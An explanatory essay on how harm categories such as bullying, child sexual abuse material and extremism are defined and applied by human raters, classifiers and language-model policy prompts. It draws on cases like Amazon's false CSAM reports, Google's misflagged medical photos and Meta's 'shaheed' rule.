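# What is lost when harmful categories can be defined without expert judgment

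## How a harm becomes a category that a machine can apply

A harm category is a named class of content or behaviour that a platform or an AI company wants its systems to block, report, remove or refuse. Examples include bullying, child sexual abuse material, violent extremism and help with building a biological weapon. A computer needs more than the name to apply a category. Somebody has to decide what the category covers, write that down, and turn the written definition into a procedure for deciding which messages fall under it.

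For many harms, defining the category calls for expert judgment, meaning decisions by people who know the harm from practice, such as investigators, clinicians or biologists. Large language models have made it much easier to do this without experts. A developer can write a definition as a paragraph of instructions, called a policy prompt, or ask a model to write it, and the model will start sorting messages by it at once. The result may be misspecification, which here means a gap between the harm people meant to target and what the written or learned definition catches.

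### One harm in four stages

Political scientists faced a similar problem long before AI companies did, when they tried to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divided the work into four levels. The first is the broad idea, or "background concept", which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. From it a researcher forms one explicit written definition, then a procedure for scoring cases, and finally the scores, or labels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the same levels to evaluating generative AI.

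The broad idea of bullying covers beatings in a playground, a group that shuts out one of its members, a manager who humiliates staff, and abuse by phone. The definition that schools and researchers commonly used was much narrower. According to the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024), it covered only unwelcome aggression that happens more than once, between people of unequal power or strength, so it did not cover a single fight between equals.

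In *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020) broke cyberbullying into five questions. Is the language aggressive? Has the target received at least two aggressive messages? Did the author mean harm? Did anyone besides the target like, share or answer the messages? Does one side hold more power? They took tweets that an existing classifier had flagged as aggressive and showed each one, inside its full thread, to three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers, who earned 12 cents a thread, first had to study five sample threads and answer six of seven quiz questions correctly. The majority answer became the label.

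The workers marked 74.8% of the tweets as aggressive, 16.1% as meant to harm and 6.6% as part of a repeated pattern. Only 0.7% counted as cyberbullying. A system that looked only for aggressive language would have flagged about a hundred of these tweets for every one that counted as bullying. In one sample thread, for example, a tweet with an obscene insult in capital letters was part of a joking exchange between friends.

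Not everyone had gone through all four stages. Ziems and colleagues compared eight earlier datasets and found that none used all five criteria, and that five were labelled without considering the surrounding conversation. The share of messages labelled as bullying ranged from 1.9% in one dataset to 29% in another. Some of that spread must come from differences between the platforms the data came from, and some presumably comes from the different definitions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) says that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the procedure, which leaves crowdworkers to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, understandings.

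Raters can agree on a label that isn't valid, meaning that it doesn't match the harm, as when three workers all mistake a joke for an attack. For Adcock and Collier, a score is valid when one can sensibly interpret it in terms of the written definition, and they treat disputes over the broad idea as a separate issue. A platform can't set those disputes aside, because a perfectly applied definition of the wrong thing still misses the harm. Wallach and colleagues add that abstract concepts have no observable, universally accepted answer to check against, so a developer has to collect several kinds of evidence. The most basic is to ask someone else whether the definition looks reasonable. In their example, on text that demeans social groups, a colleague might notice that a careful list of linguistic patterns omits common slurs.

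### One rule or many views

Raters may disagree because some have misapplied an instruction or because they hold different beliefs about what is harmful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should choose in advance which kind of disagreement to look for. Prescriptive annotation imposes one rule, so any disagreement points to a careless rater or a gap in the guidelines. Descriptive annotation records each rater's view, so disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to know.

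They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts with 60 people in three groups of 20. The first group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
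|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than no definition. People who received it seem to have applied their own views, much like those the researchers had asked for their opinions. This is a reason to doubt that a sentence or two can settle a category, although these raters were human and a language model may handle a short definition differently.

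A platform that enforces a policy needs prescriptive annotation, which also lets outsiders read the guidelines and object to them. But 93.7% agreement shows only that twenty people read the same document in the same way, and if the document describes hate speech badly, they will all repeat its mistakes. Descriptive annotation can reveal such mistakes because it shows which people see harm in which comments. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. However, this approach can take many people to label a few examples. One project they mention gathered labels from 641 people and could cover only 15 examples.

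Somebody still has to write the guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues say this takes knowledge of the topic and the data. Experience alone does not produce a shared definition. Dave Willner, who wrote much of Facebook's early rulebook and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, recalled an example in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024). He had asked twelve Facebook employees, each with about a year of practice, to classify child abuse material independently. They agreed about 40% of the time.

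### Six points where misspecification enters

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the four stages. For harm categories, it helps to divide the slippage more finely and to follow the label after someone has applied it. The table lists six points where slippage can enter, with bullying as the example.

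| Entry point | How it goes wrong | What an expert can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of concept | The system looks for rude language when the harm is sustained cruelty to one person | Knowledge of which behaviour does the damage |
| Wording | The definition requires repetition and misses one humiliating photo that a whole school shares | Exceptions and borderline cases |
| Examples | Sample messages come without their threads, so banter counts as attack | Known cases, including harmless ones that look bad |
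| Threshold | The cut-off buries reviewers in false alarms, or lets serious cases through | A sense of what a miss costs compared with a false alarm |
| Use of the label | A label good enough for hiding a comment becomes grounds for expelling a pupil | Knowledge of what follows, and someone who answers for the decision |
| Upkeep | The definition stands still while the behaviour changes | Early word of new cases from practice |

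A team can choose a concept because it is easy to detect, without noticing that it has made a choice. Ziems and colleagues report that classifiers that work from vocabulary find aggressive language reliably but do poorly on intent, power and repetition. A team using such a classifier may end up labelling swearing as bullying. Sometimes people openly let their methods limit which harms they cover. In a dispute over which harms "AI safety" should include, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) argue in *Risk of What?* for adding psychological harm but leaving out harm to whole social groups and structures, because they think present safety methods cannot cope with it.

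A written rule fails when its writer and reader understand the same phrase differently. Willner recalled that when Facebook first sent nudity review to contractors in India, the rules listed particular things to remove and then added anything else that was sexually explicit. A moderator began to take down photos of people kissing and holding hands. More examples would have helped, but examples can be mislabelled. Developers usually test a classifier on a golden set, a collection of items whose labels they treat as correct. If the people who labelled it misread the policy, a classifier that makes the same mistakes will get a perfect score.

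Yes-or-no labels are very easy to reuse. But Wallach and colleagues warn that a measurement can be valid enough in one context and invalid in another, so a team should check validity again whenever it uses the same instrument for a new purpose.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Choosing the threshold takes some arithmetic because intuition about rare events is unreliable. Recall is the share of real violations that a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the violation is.

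Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 break the rule. Its classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, so it catches 95 violations and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged conversations, on average, for each real violation.

Better recall hardly helps, because precision would rise only to about 1% even if the classifier caught all 100 violations. A large gain requires fewer false alarms. Suppose that someone who knows the field notices that most of the false alarms share a feature, perhaps that they are friends joking, and writes an exclusion that cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The false alarms fall to about 1,000 and precision rises to about 8.7%. Most flags are still wrong, but reviewers have roughly a tenth of the work. For half of the flags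 to be right, the classifier could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless conversations.

A golden set can hide all this. On a test with 100 violations and 100 harmless conversations, the original classifier, with the same error rates, would make 95 correct flags and one false one, for a precision of 99%. Precision on a set enriched with violations is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Researchers still have good reason to build such sets. Ziems and colleagues selected aggressive tweets beforehand because a random sample would have held too few cases of bullying to study.

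### Harm words widen

A definition that was once right can go out of date, and words for harm tend to broaden over time. Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychology's concepts of harm had expanded outward to new kinds of behaviour and downward to milder behaviour. In *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021), Haslam, Tse and De Deyne describe this happening to bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The term spread outward to workplaces, shunning and the internet, and downward to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or higher power.

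There is decent evidence that concepts of harm have generally widened, with some exceptions. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 in which words such as "bullying", "trauma" and "harassment" became more frequent and some of the concepts broadened. However, a meta-analysis of successive editions of the American psychiatric manual found no overall loosening of diagnostic criteria, although a few diagnoses, including autism, did widen. Widening is not simply an error, because it brings neglected suffering into view, but it may also trivialise severe cases and restrict what people can say.

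Sometimes experts widen a definition on purpose. In June 2023, a group convened by UNESCO and the World Anti-Bullying Forum, with fourteen named members, agreed on a new definition of school bullying after an international conference had commented on a draft. The definition describes bullying as a "damaging social process" that is "often", rather than always, repeated, and that involves a power imbalance arising from social and institutional norms. The UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying also said that a single offline incident does not necessarily count as bullying, though the school must still deal with it. According to the Chair, a single harmful post online can count if others are highly likely to share it.

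A specialist would know about that exception, but a quick definition would probably omit it. The new wording as a whole would still be hard for a moderator or a machine to apply, because nobody can infer institutional norms from a single message. A classifier trained on the old definition will also keep applying that definition until someone retrains the classifier. If a prompt contains only the word "bullying", how broadly the model applies it depends on the model's training, so the category could change with the next model even if nobody decided to change it.

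### From a page of rules to a prompt

Facebook's early years show how a platform came to write definitions, and who wrote them. Klonick (2018) reconstructed this history in *The New Governors* from interviews with former staff. Moderators first worked from about a page of things to delete, with no reasons given. Willner remembered items like "Hitler and naked people". Charlotte Willner, who also moderated there, summed up most of her training as "Feel bad? Take it down."

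This worked tolerably while the moderators were recent graduates in California and most of the users were American students. Then the user base spread across the world, and from 2009 the company opened offices abroad and began to outsource the reviewing. Dave Willner set out to remove every term that called for a value judgment. "You cannot tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes in them," he told Klonick; the instruction has to specify something like orange hats. Working from the old list and his own experience as a moderator, he wrote most of the first full draft, roughly 15,000 words, in 2009. By 2018 the internal document ran to more than eighty pages. Software did not simply replace clinicians and investigators as the source of such definitions, because on this platform the first detailed code was largely the work of a moderator trying to get the same answer from everyone.

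Precise rules are easy to apply and check, but they catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Jud Hoffman, who became Facebook's global policy manager, explained that the traditional definition of bullying depends on social power and a history of contact, neither of which a moderator could see from a reported post. As a substitute, Facebook took down a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they did not like it. Hoffman was sure that people gamed the rule, and he told Klonick that he still did not know whether it was the right call.

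Long rulebooks were also hard for reviewers to use. Willner estimates that people who make a thousand decisions a day can work with perhaps five or six pages. They soon rely on a rough memory of those pages. Companies then trained classifiers on the reviewers' decisions. The classifiers were fast and spared people some of the worst material, but they reproduced the reviewers' inconsistencies, and their decisions came without reasons. A policy change required thousands or tens of thousands of new labels, so the classifiers usually lagged behind the rules. Platforms relied on them anyway, especially after the pandemic reduced the number of human reviewers in 2020. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) treats automated moderation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

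Policy prompts removed the wait, because a language model can take in a policy of hundreds of pages for each decision, and its answers change as soon as the author changes a sentence. Willner recalled that when OpenAI staff first got access to GPT-4, he and a few engineers took a week or two to reach more than 90% consistency between the model's decisions and his own. That figure measures agreement with Willner, who wrote the policy, so its validity still depended on what he knew about the harm. Companies have since built models just to apply policies, and Meta has begun to hand content enforcement to AI.

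## Child sexual abuse material: from specialist analysts to automated reports

Few people think platforms should host child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so people argue about this category much less than about bullying or hate speech. Applying it is still hard, as Willner's exercise with Facebook employees showed. For years companies avoided this difficulty by having specialists make the first decision about a file and using computers to find copies of it. Software now also makes many of the first decisions about pictures and conversations no specialist has seen.

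### The analysts' list

The core of the category in US federal law is a visual record of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. The law also covers altered images of an identifiable child and computer-generated images that look just like real ones. Part of the definition requires no sexual act and depends on how an image presents a child. Courts have had to develop tests for that part. The best known, from *United States v. Dost* (1986), has six factors, including the setting and the image's apparent purpose, and two careful people can weigh them differently.

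Companies wanted a system that was quicker to apply, and they settled on four categories. A letter gives the age group (A for a child before puberty, B for an older child) and a number gives the type of conduct (1 for a sexual act, 2 for other material that meets the legal definition). A code such as A1 lets a company and an investigator sort files the same way, but it doesn't record who the child is or whether the abuse may still be going on.

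Specialists fill in some of that. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that has run a national reporting line, the CyberTipline, since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts label each file with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and other details that help police decide what to open first. They labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025.

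They also use a category that nobody could derive from the statute. It covers pictures of identified victims that may not meet the legal threshold, such as an innocuous photo that circulates alongside abuse images of the same child. NCMEC asks platforms to take these down too. Such a photo may look like any other to a stranger, or to a model that has only the picture, but the analyst recognises it because she knows the case.

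### Finding copies

Hash matching lets companies reuse the analysts' decisions. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file to identify it, like a fingerprint. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. A company checks each upload's hash against the list, so its own staff don't have to classify files the analysts have already reviewed.

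NCMEC's systems recognise known files automatically, which saves a lot of repeated work. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and fewer than half were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over twenty years. Automatic recognition means analysts see less of this material and can spend their time on new files, where a child may be in danger now.

The simplest kind of hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Companies therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when somebody crops or compresses a picture. If each hash is a row of 256 ones and zeros, two unrelated pictures will differ in about half the positions on average, while a picture and its resized copy will differ in only a few. The operator has to choose how many differences still count as a match. Allowing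 more differences catches more altered copies, but at some point it also starts to match unrelated pictures.

Amazon's reports show how many false positives a loose matching threshold can produce. The company scanned public web data before training its AI models on it, and in 2025 it sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports of possible CSAM. According to a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), the tool compared files with a database of known material and used an "over-inclusive threshold". After people checked the results, Amazon (2026) reported in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that of 1,098,047 detections, 4,376 were CSAM and 99.60% were false positives.

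That is a precision of 0.4%, or about one real file in every 251 reports. Amazon had scanned billions of items, so the tool wrongly flagged at most about one harmless item in a thousand, which is not an especially high false positive rate. Most reports were still wrong because real cases were far rarer than that. The threshold was reasonable for its first purpose, cleaning training data, because a company loses almost nothing by throwing out a million harmless pictures. The trouble came when Amazon used the same unchecked labels to report crimes.

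The mistake affected public statistics. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, and more than 1.1 million of them came from this one Amazon account. Amazon has since retracted the false reports. Its photo storage service had avoided the problem by having people verify each match. That service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

### Pictures that nobody has catalogued

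Hash matching cannot find new abuse, because somebody must first have put the file on the list. A classifier can, because it learns from labelled examples and scores each new file by how much it resembles them. A correct hash match can be traced to a person's decision about that particular picture, but a classifier's score for a new file cannot.

Facebook had relied on photo matching for years when its head of safety announced a newer approach in *New Technology to Fight Child Exploitation* (Davis, 2018). *Facebook removes 8.7 million child pornography images in last three months* (Reuters, 2018) described a machine-learning tool that looked for pictures containing both nudity and a child, and reported that it had helped moderators remove 8.7 million images in a quarter. This criterion is much simpler than the legal definition. It ignores the purpose of a picture, so it also covers many family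 photos.

The second half of that test, deciding whether somebody is a child, can be hard. Michael Keller reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that Facebook told moderators who could not judge a person's age to "err on the side of an adult". With that threshold, the company would not report some teenagers as victims.

Doctors use the Tanner stages, named after the paediatrician James Tanner, to divide puberty into five steps by physical development. Expert witnesses in American prosecutions began using the stages to testify about the probable ages of people in seized images. In a 1998 letter to the journal *Pediatrics*, *Misuse of Tanner Puberty Stages to Estimate Chronologic Age*, Arlan Rosenbloom and Tanner himself called this practice "wholly illegitimate".

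Their reason was that the witnesses were using the method backwards. A doctor who knows a patient's age uses the stage to find out whether the patient is maturing early or late, whereas an investigator knows only the stage and wants the age. Healthy children can reach the same stage years apart, so the stage doesn't establish a child's age, and Rosenbloom and Tanner pointed out that no equation existed for the conversion. The people they were warning included doctors, so a medical qualification was evidently not enough without attention to what the scale was for. A developer who trained a model on ages estimated in this way would build the same error into every label.

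The grid separates younger from older children by development, which a picture may show. The legal line at 18 depends on age alone, and near that line the dependable evidence is a birth date, which investigators can get once they have identified the victim.

### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his small son had a painful infection. A nurse asked for photographs ahead of a video consultation, and the doctor looked at them and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them. Two days later Google shut the account, and he lost his email, contacts, years of family photos and his phone number. Google also reported him. Kashmir Hill described the case in the *New York Times* in 2022, along with a nearly identical one involving a father in Houston.

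The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

A picture taken so that a doctor can treat a child does not fit the legal definition, so the category's wording was not at fault. Of the six entry points, "examples" fits best, because the classifier received the picture without the nurse's request, just as a bullying classifier receives a joke between friends without its thread. It is not public whether Google's training data contained enough medical pictures, but even a large number might not have helped, because abusive and medical pictures can look alike.

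Google told reporters that child safety specialists reviewed flagged content and consulted paediatricians to recognise cases in which a parent was seeking medical advice. Software had therefore not simply replaced the experts, but the reviewers seem to have had little more than the pictures to judge from. The police, who had the rest of the account, cleared him.

The error did far more harm because of how Google used the label. A doubtful score is a reasonable ground for a closer look, but Google treated its reviewers' conclusion as a ground for closing a customer's account, and stood by it after the police disagreed. In its own letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) described a rule that, at least on paper, separates decisions about content from decisions about accounts. Under that rule, Meta removes violating content whatever the person's motive, but may spare the account if the intent does not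 appear malicious.

Nobody outside the companies can say how common such cases are. Hill reports that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over CSAM in 2021. The two wrongly accused fathers are a tiny fraction of that, but the known cases are surely an undercount, because people accused of this offence have good reason not to talk to newspapers.

### The "junk" tips

In February 2026, the *Guardian* reported that American investigators had testified that many of the tips they received from Meta were "junk". New Mexico had taken Meta to trial over child safety. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the jury heard Meta was sending an overwhelming number of tips while groomers could still reach children on its platforms.

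NCMEC described more specific faults in a letter to Grassley the following month. Meta had filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about online enticement and sex trafficking, many of which police could not pursue. NCMEC also complained of duplicates, violent content with no connection to children, and false positives from a tool that flags users suspected of lying about their age.

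The reports often lacked the reason for suspicion. According to Meta's account of feedback from law enforcement, when its age classifier judged that a self-declared adult was a minor, the report lacked an adequate explanation. Investigators then did not have the grounds to persuade a judge to let them request the user's records, and they had too few people to check on the child in person.

Raw totals are a poor guide to how the burden changed. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, but Souras, testifying for NCMEC, explained that a drop was expected because Meta had begun to bundle viral posts into single reports. The 2025 total, 21.3 million, was only slightly higher than in 2024, but reports of online enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%.

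Much of that rise came from the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to report enticement and trafficking in the same way as CSAM. These harms happen largely in conversation, where there may be no file to match, and a company has to judge the ages and intentions of two people from what they type. Companies face fines if they knowingly fail to report, which pushes them to report when in doubt. But they have no duty to search for abuse or to supply timely and substantive information about what they find, as Shehan (2026) told the Senate on NCMEC's behalf.

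Meta replied that it had made more than 100 technical improvements to its reporting since May 2024, and gave several explanations for the problems.

| Cause, according to Meta | What reached investigators | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The REPORT Act | A surge of enticement reports, including less serious ones | A lower-priority report type, from September 2025 |
| Wider scanning of Instagram in mid-2025 | Duplicate reports about the same conversations | Fixes to remove duplicates |
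| The age classifier | Reports about self-declared adults, with too little explanation | At least 30 messages of context, and a note where the ages conflict |
| A fault in bundling media files | Gore unrelated to child exploitation | A repair in December 2025, and extra gore filters |
| A coding error at NCMEC | Low-priority reports sent straight to local task forces | A correction after Meta found the error in January 2026 |

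Meta says that the last correction alone cut the non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. If so, a routing mistake at the specialists' own clearing house caused a large part of what investigators were complaining about. Meta has an obvious interest in this version of events. Still, the age classifier is the only item in this list that clearly involves a model making a doubtful judgment, and Meta had used it for years, so it can't easily explain a sudden surge by itself. Nobody knows how many of the self-declared adults really were adults. Somebody would have to establish their ages, and investigators had told Meta that they lacked the resources to do so.

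Other companies' reports failed in different ways. NCMEC said that TikTok routinely sent it content unrelated to child exploitation, which means the category was being misapplied. A better classifier would have helped there, but not with the reports from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. More than 90% of those were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user. The underlying detections may have been sound, and xAI later resubmitted the reports with more detail.

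By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had "significantly" improved their reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes. Amazon now has people confirm its public-web detections before it reports them. Meta changed its process to ensure that the conduct it reports meets the legal threshold. The list includes a false positive rate only for Amazon, so outsiders cannot check how much the other companies have improved.

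### Why somebody has to open the file

Human review also affects when police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies. If a company's reviewer has already opened a file, police may generally look at what the reviewer saw without a warrant, but they need one to go further.

*United States v. Wilson* (2021) turned on what counts as going further. Google's software had matched four email attachments to files that its employees had viewed and classified at some earlier time. It reported the attachments with the code A1, but no employee opened them. A police agent in San Diego then did so without a warrant, and used what he saw to obtain one. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the agent had learned more from the pictures than Google's code could tell him. His viewing was therefore a new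 search, and the court threw out the conviction.

Appeals courts in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020) disagreed with *Wilson* and let police open files after a hash match, reasoning that a reliable match leaves little for them to discover. A fourth court sided with *Wilson* in 2024. All four cases involved copies of known files, which favours the police. When a classifier flags a new picture, nobody has seen even the original, so the argument that the company has already done the search is weaker.

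Automated reports can delay investigations because a tip that no person has viewed requires a warrant. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, a warrant can take days or weeks, and automated reports often lack the details that investigators need to apply for one. If a tip has no explanation, it may not justify a warrant. A company that replaces reviewers with AI, as Meta has begun to do, may therefore slow investigations even if the AI is more accurate than the reviewers were.

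However, an employee with no expertise can satisfy the rule by opening the file, even if they cannot tell a medical photograph from a criminal one.

### What people could not have found by hand

Without automated detection, investigators would hear of far fewer cases. Companies filed more than 99% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025, and the public filed about 170,000. NCMEC used companies' alerts, its internal systems and manual review to identify more than 53,000 reports that year as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

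In December 2020, a change in EU privacy law stopped companies from voluntarily scanning for CSAM. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. That exemption expired on April 3, 2026. The 58% drop was a substantial loss, even though some of the missing reports would have been duplicates or mistakes and a fall in reports does not mean that abuse fell.

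Meta works on the largest scale. It says in *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) that it removed 36 million pieces of content for child exploitation in 2025. According to The Pioneer's *Meta deploys AI tools to curb child abuse ads* (2026), the company acted on 33.2 million pieces on Facebook and Instagram in the first six months of 2026, over 97% of them before anyone had reported them. No team of analysts could search the posts of 3.5 billion users for such material.

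The 97% is the share of the items Meta acted on that Meta found before its users did. It doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out anything that both Meta and its users missed, or precision, because it includes wrongly removed pictures. Meta also removes more than the law defines as CSAM, including written descriptions and images of children who do not exist. The near doubling of the pace could reflect more abuse, better detection or a looser threshold, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

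Meta's systems check the images, video and text of each advert before it runs. In July 2026, after news reports about Instagram adverts in India, the Indian government ordered Meta to disable adverts that led to abuse material. Such an advert can be harmless in itself, because the illegal material is on another site. A system that checks only what an advert shows will approve it, however accurate the system is, because its definition of a harmful advert leaves out where the advert leads.

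In October Meta announced a large language model to detect what it calls "signposting". MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) quotes the company's definition, which covers "seemingly benign ad content" that Meta strongly suspects of covertly leading people to illegal content or harmful activity. Meta also began to assess where an advert leads as well as what it shows, and assigned an AI agent to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. A language model is a plausible tool for detecting signposting because it can weigh an odd phrase together with other clues where a keyword filter would find nothing. But a category that rests on strong suspicion is bound to catch some innocent advertisers, and Meta has not said how many.

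The new model would not have been the main remedy for every failure that year. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), the non-profit Tech Transparency Project found more than 300 adverts on Facebook and Instagram that themselves contained suspected CSAM and had reached more than 29,000 people. The adverts broke Meta's existing rules, and its ordinary checks should have stopped them.

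Specialists still contribute to the new system. Meta told Grassley that it employs former FBI investigators and former federal prosecutors of child exploitation, who monitor how offenders' networks behave and pass new code words to the teams that build its detection tools.

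## Extremism: banned lists, war footage and the word "shaheed"

Once an analyst has classified a picture as CSAM, almost any copy of it is illegal to share, so a hash can stand in for her decision. This works less well for extremism. The group that filmed an execution may use the video to recruit, a newspaper may use it to inform readers, and a prosecutor may use it to help convict the killer, and all three copies can have the same hash.

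In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people. According to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020), the court relied largely on seven videos from social media, some posted by his own unit, presumably as a boast. A platform that removed the videos at once would have been following a sensible rule, but it might also have destroyed the case.

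### Who is speaking, or what the post does

A company can define extremism with a list of banned organisations and people, removing their posts and other people's posts that praise them. Or it can judge each post by what it does, such as inciting violence, recruiting, reporting or condemning. A list is far easier to apply, since a moderator or a program only has to recognise a name, a flag or a face. Judging what a post does requires some idea of why the person posted it, and people rarely explain that in a caption.

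Meta combines the two approaches. Its "Dangerous Organizations and Individuals" policy starts from a list, then makes exceptions for posts that report on, neutrally discuss or condemn the groups and people on it. But users have to make their purpose clear, or Meta removes the post.

Exceptions also fail when a reviewer checks only whether a person is on the banned list. In 2017 an Emirati journalist posted a photo of Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, overlaid with a rainbow Pride flag. Facebook's rules allowed satire, but the company removed the image because Nasrallah was on its list, according to Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error* (2022).

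### Syrian war footage on YouTube

In the same month as the al-Werfalli warrant, YouTube announced that it was using machine learning to find terrorist and violent extremist content. Islamic State had been flooding platforms with propaganda since about 2014, and supporters could repost a single video many thousands of times.

Syrian journalists and monitoring groups soon found that footage of the war was disappearing too. Local reporters, medics and rescue workers had filmed much of it. Their videos had a lot in common with propaganda, including armed men, explosions, bodies and Arabic captions. YouTube has not published the classifier's training data, so outsiders can't say exactly what it learned, but a system that goes by appearance could easily confuse the two.

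By June 2020 the Syrian Archive, a project that collects and verifies footage of abuses, had preserved about 1.75 million YouTube videos, of which 361,061, or 21%, were no longer online. That figure covers several years and includes videos that their owners deleted, and some of the rest may have been real propaganda, so it doesn't measure wrongful removals in 2017. About 12% of the tweets in the same archive were gone, which suggests that ordinary deletion doesn't explain all the missing YouTube videos, although the two collections may differ in other ways. Human Rights Watch also checked 5,396 links in its own reports and found that 619 no longer worked. Most showed an error message that gave no reason.

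The classifier had no information about weapons, places or the laws of war. In April 2015, a channel linked to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, posted a silent video of objects drifting down on parachutes. A moderator with a list of banned groups would have learned only that the source was suspect. Staff at Human Rights Watch traced the scene to a village by matching landmarks to satellite images, and identified the parachutes as part of an American cluster weapon. US policy barred its use in areas where civilians normally lived. The US government suspended new deliveries of the weapon in 2016, partly because of such evidence. The video is no longer on YouTube.

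Sometimes only one person has the relevant knowledge. In September 2015 the US-led coalition in Iraq posted an aerial video captioned as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo saw it and recognised his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. No reviewer or model could have worked this out from the footage, so better classification alone wouldn't have protected the evidence. Somebody had to keep a copy, as journalists did before the coalition took the video down.

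American companies have to preserve CSAM and send it to NCMEC. No equivalent body receives footage of war crimes, and international investigators generally can't compel a company to hand it over. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive for this footage, similar to the system for CSAM. Volunteers can't save all of it, because automated systems may remove a video before anyone outside the company has seen it.

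YouTube said that until March 2020, people reviewed the extremist content its systems flagged before it was removed. If so, human reviewers approved the removal of Syrian footage. They may have lacked both the training to recognise evidence and the time to look for it.

Still, as with CSAM, there was too much material for any team of specialists to review. Facebook took down 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda" in the first three months of 2020, and its systems had flagged 99.3% of them before any user did. Users appealed fewer than 3% of these removals. Facebook restored 22,900 pieces after appeals and almost nine times as many, 199,200, after finding the mistakes itself. A low appeal rate is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate.

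### A word that always counted as praise

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word that many other languages have borrowed. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr", but people also use it for accident victims and for soldiers and civilians killed in wars. It can also be a first name or a surname. Until 2024, Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list, because "martyr" normally implies approval in English. None of the usual exceptions applied. Each removal also brought a severe strike, which moved the user more quickly towards losing the account.

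Meta told its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that it funds to review its decisions, that the word "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (Oversight Board, 2024) gives examples of what Meta would remove under the rule, including a resident's complaint about the state of a road named after a listed "shaheed" and a government's announcement of a listed man's death that used the word. The rule allowed people to call an attack's victim "shaheed", but Meta was likely to remove the post by mistake if it also named the attackers.

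Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020 and consulted more than forty people and organisations, including linguists and counterterrorism specialists. They said the word's meaning depended on context, but they did not agree on a replacement for the rule, and Meta worried about whether reviewers could apply a subtler one to so many posts. Meta knew its definition was wrong for many uses of the word but kept it because it was easy to enforce. In February 2023 it asked the Board for advice.

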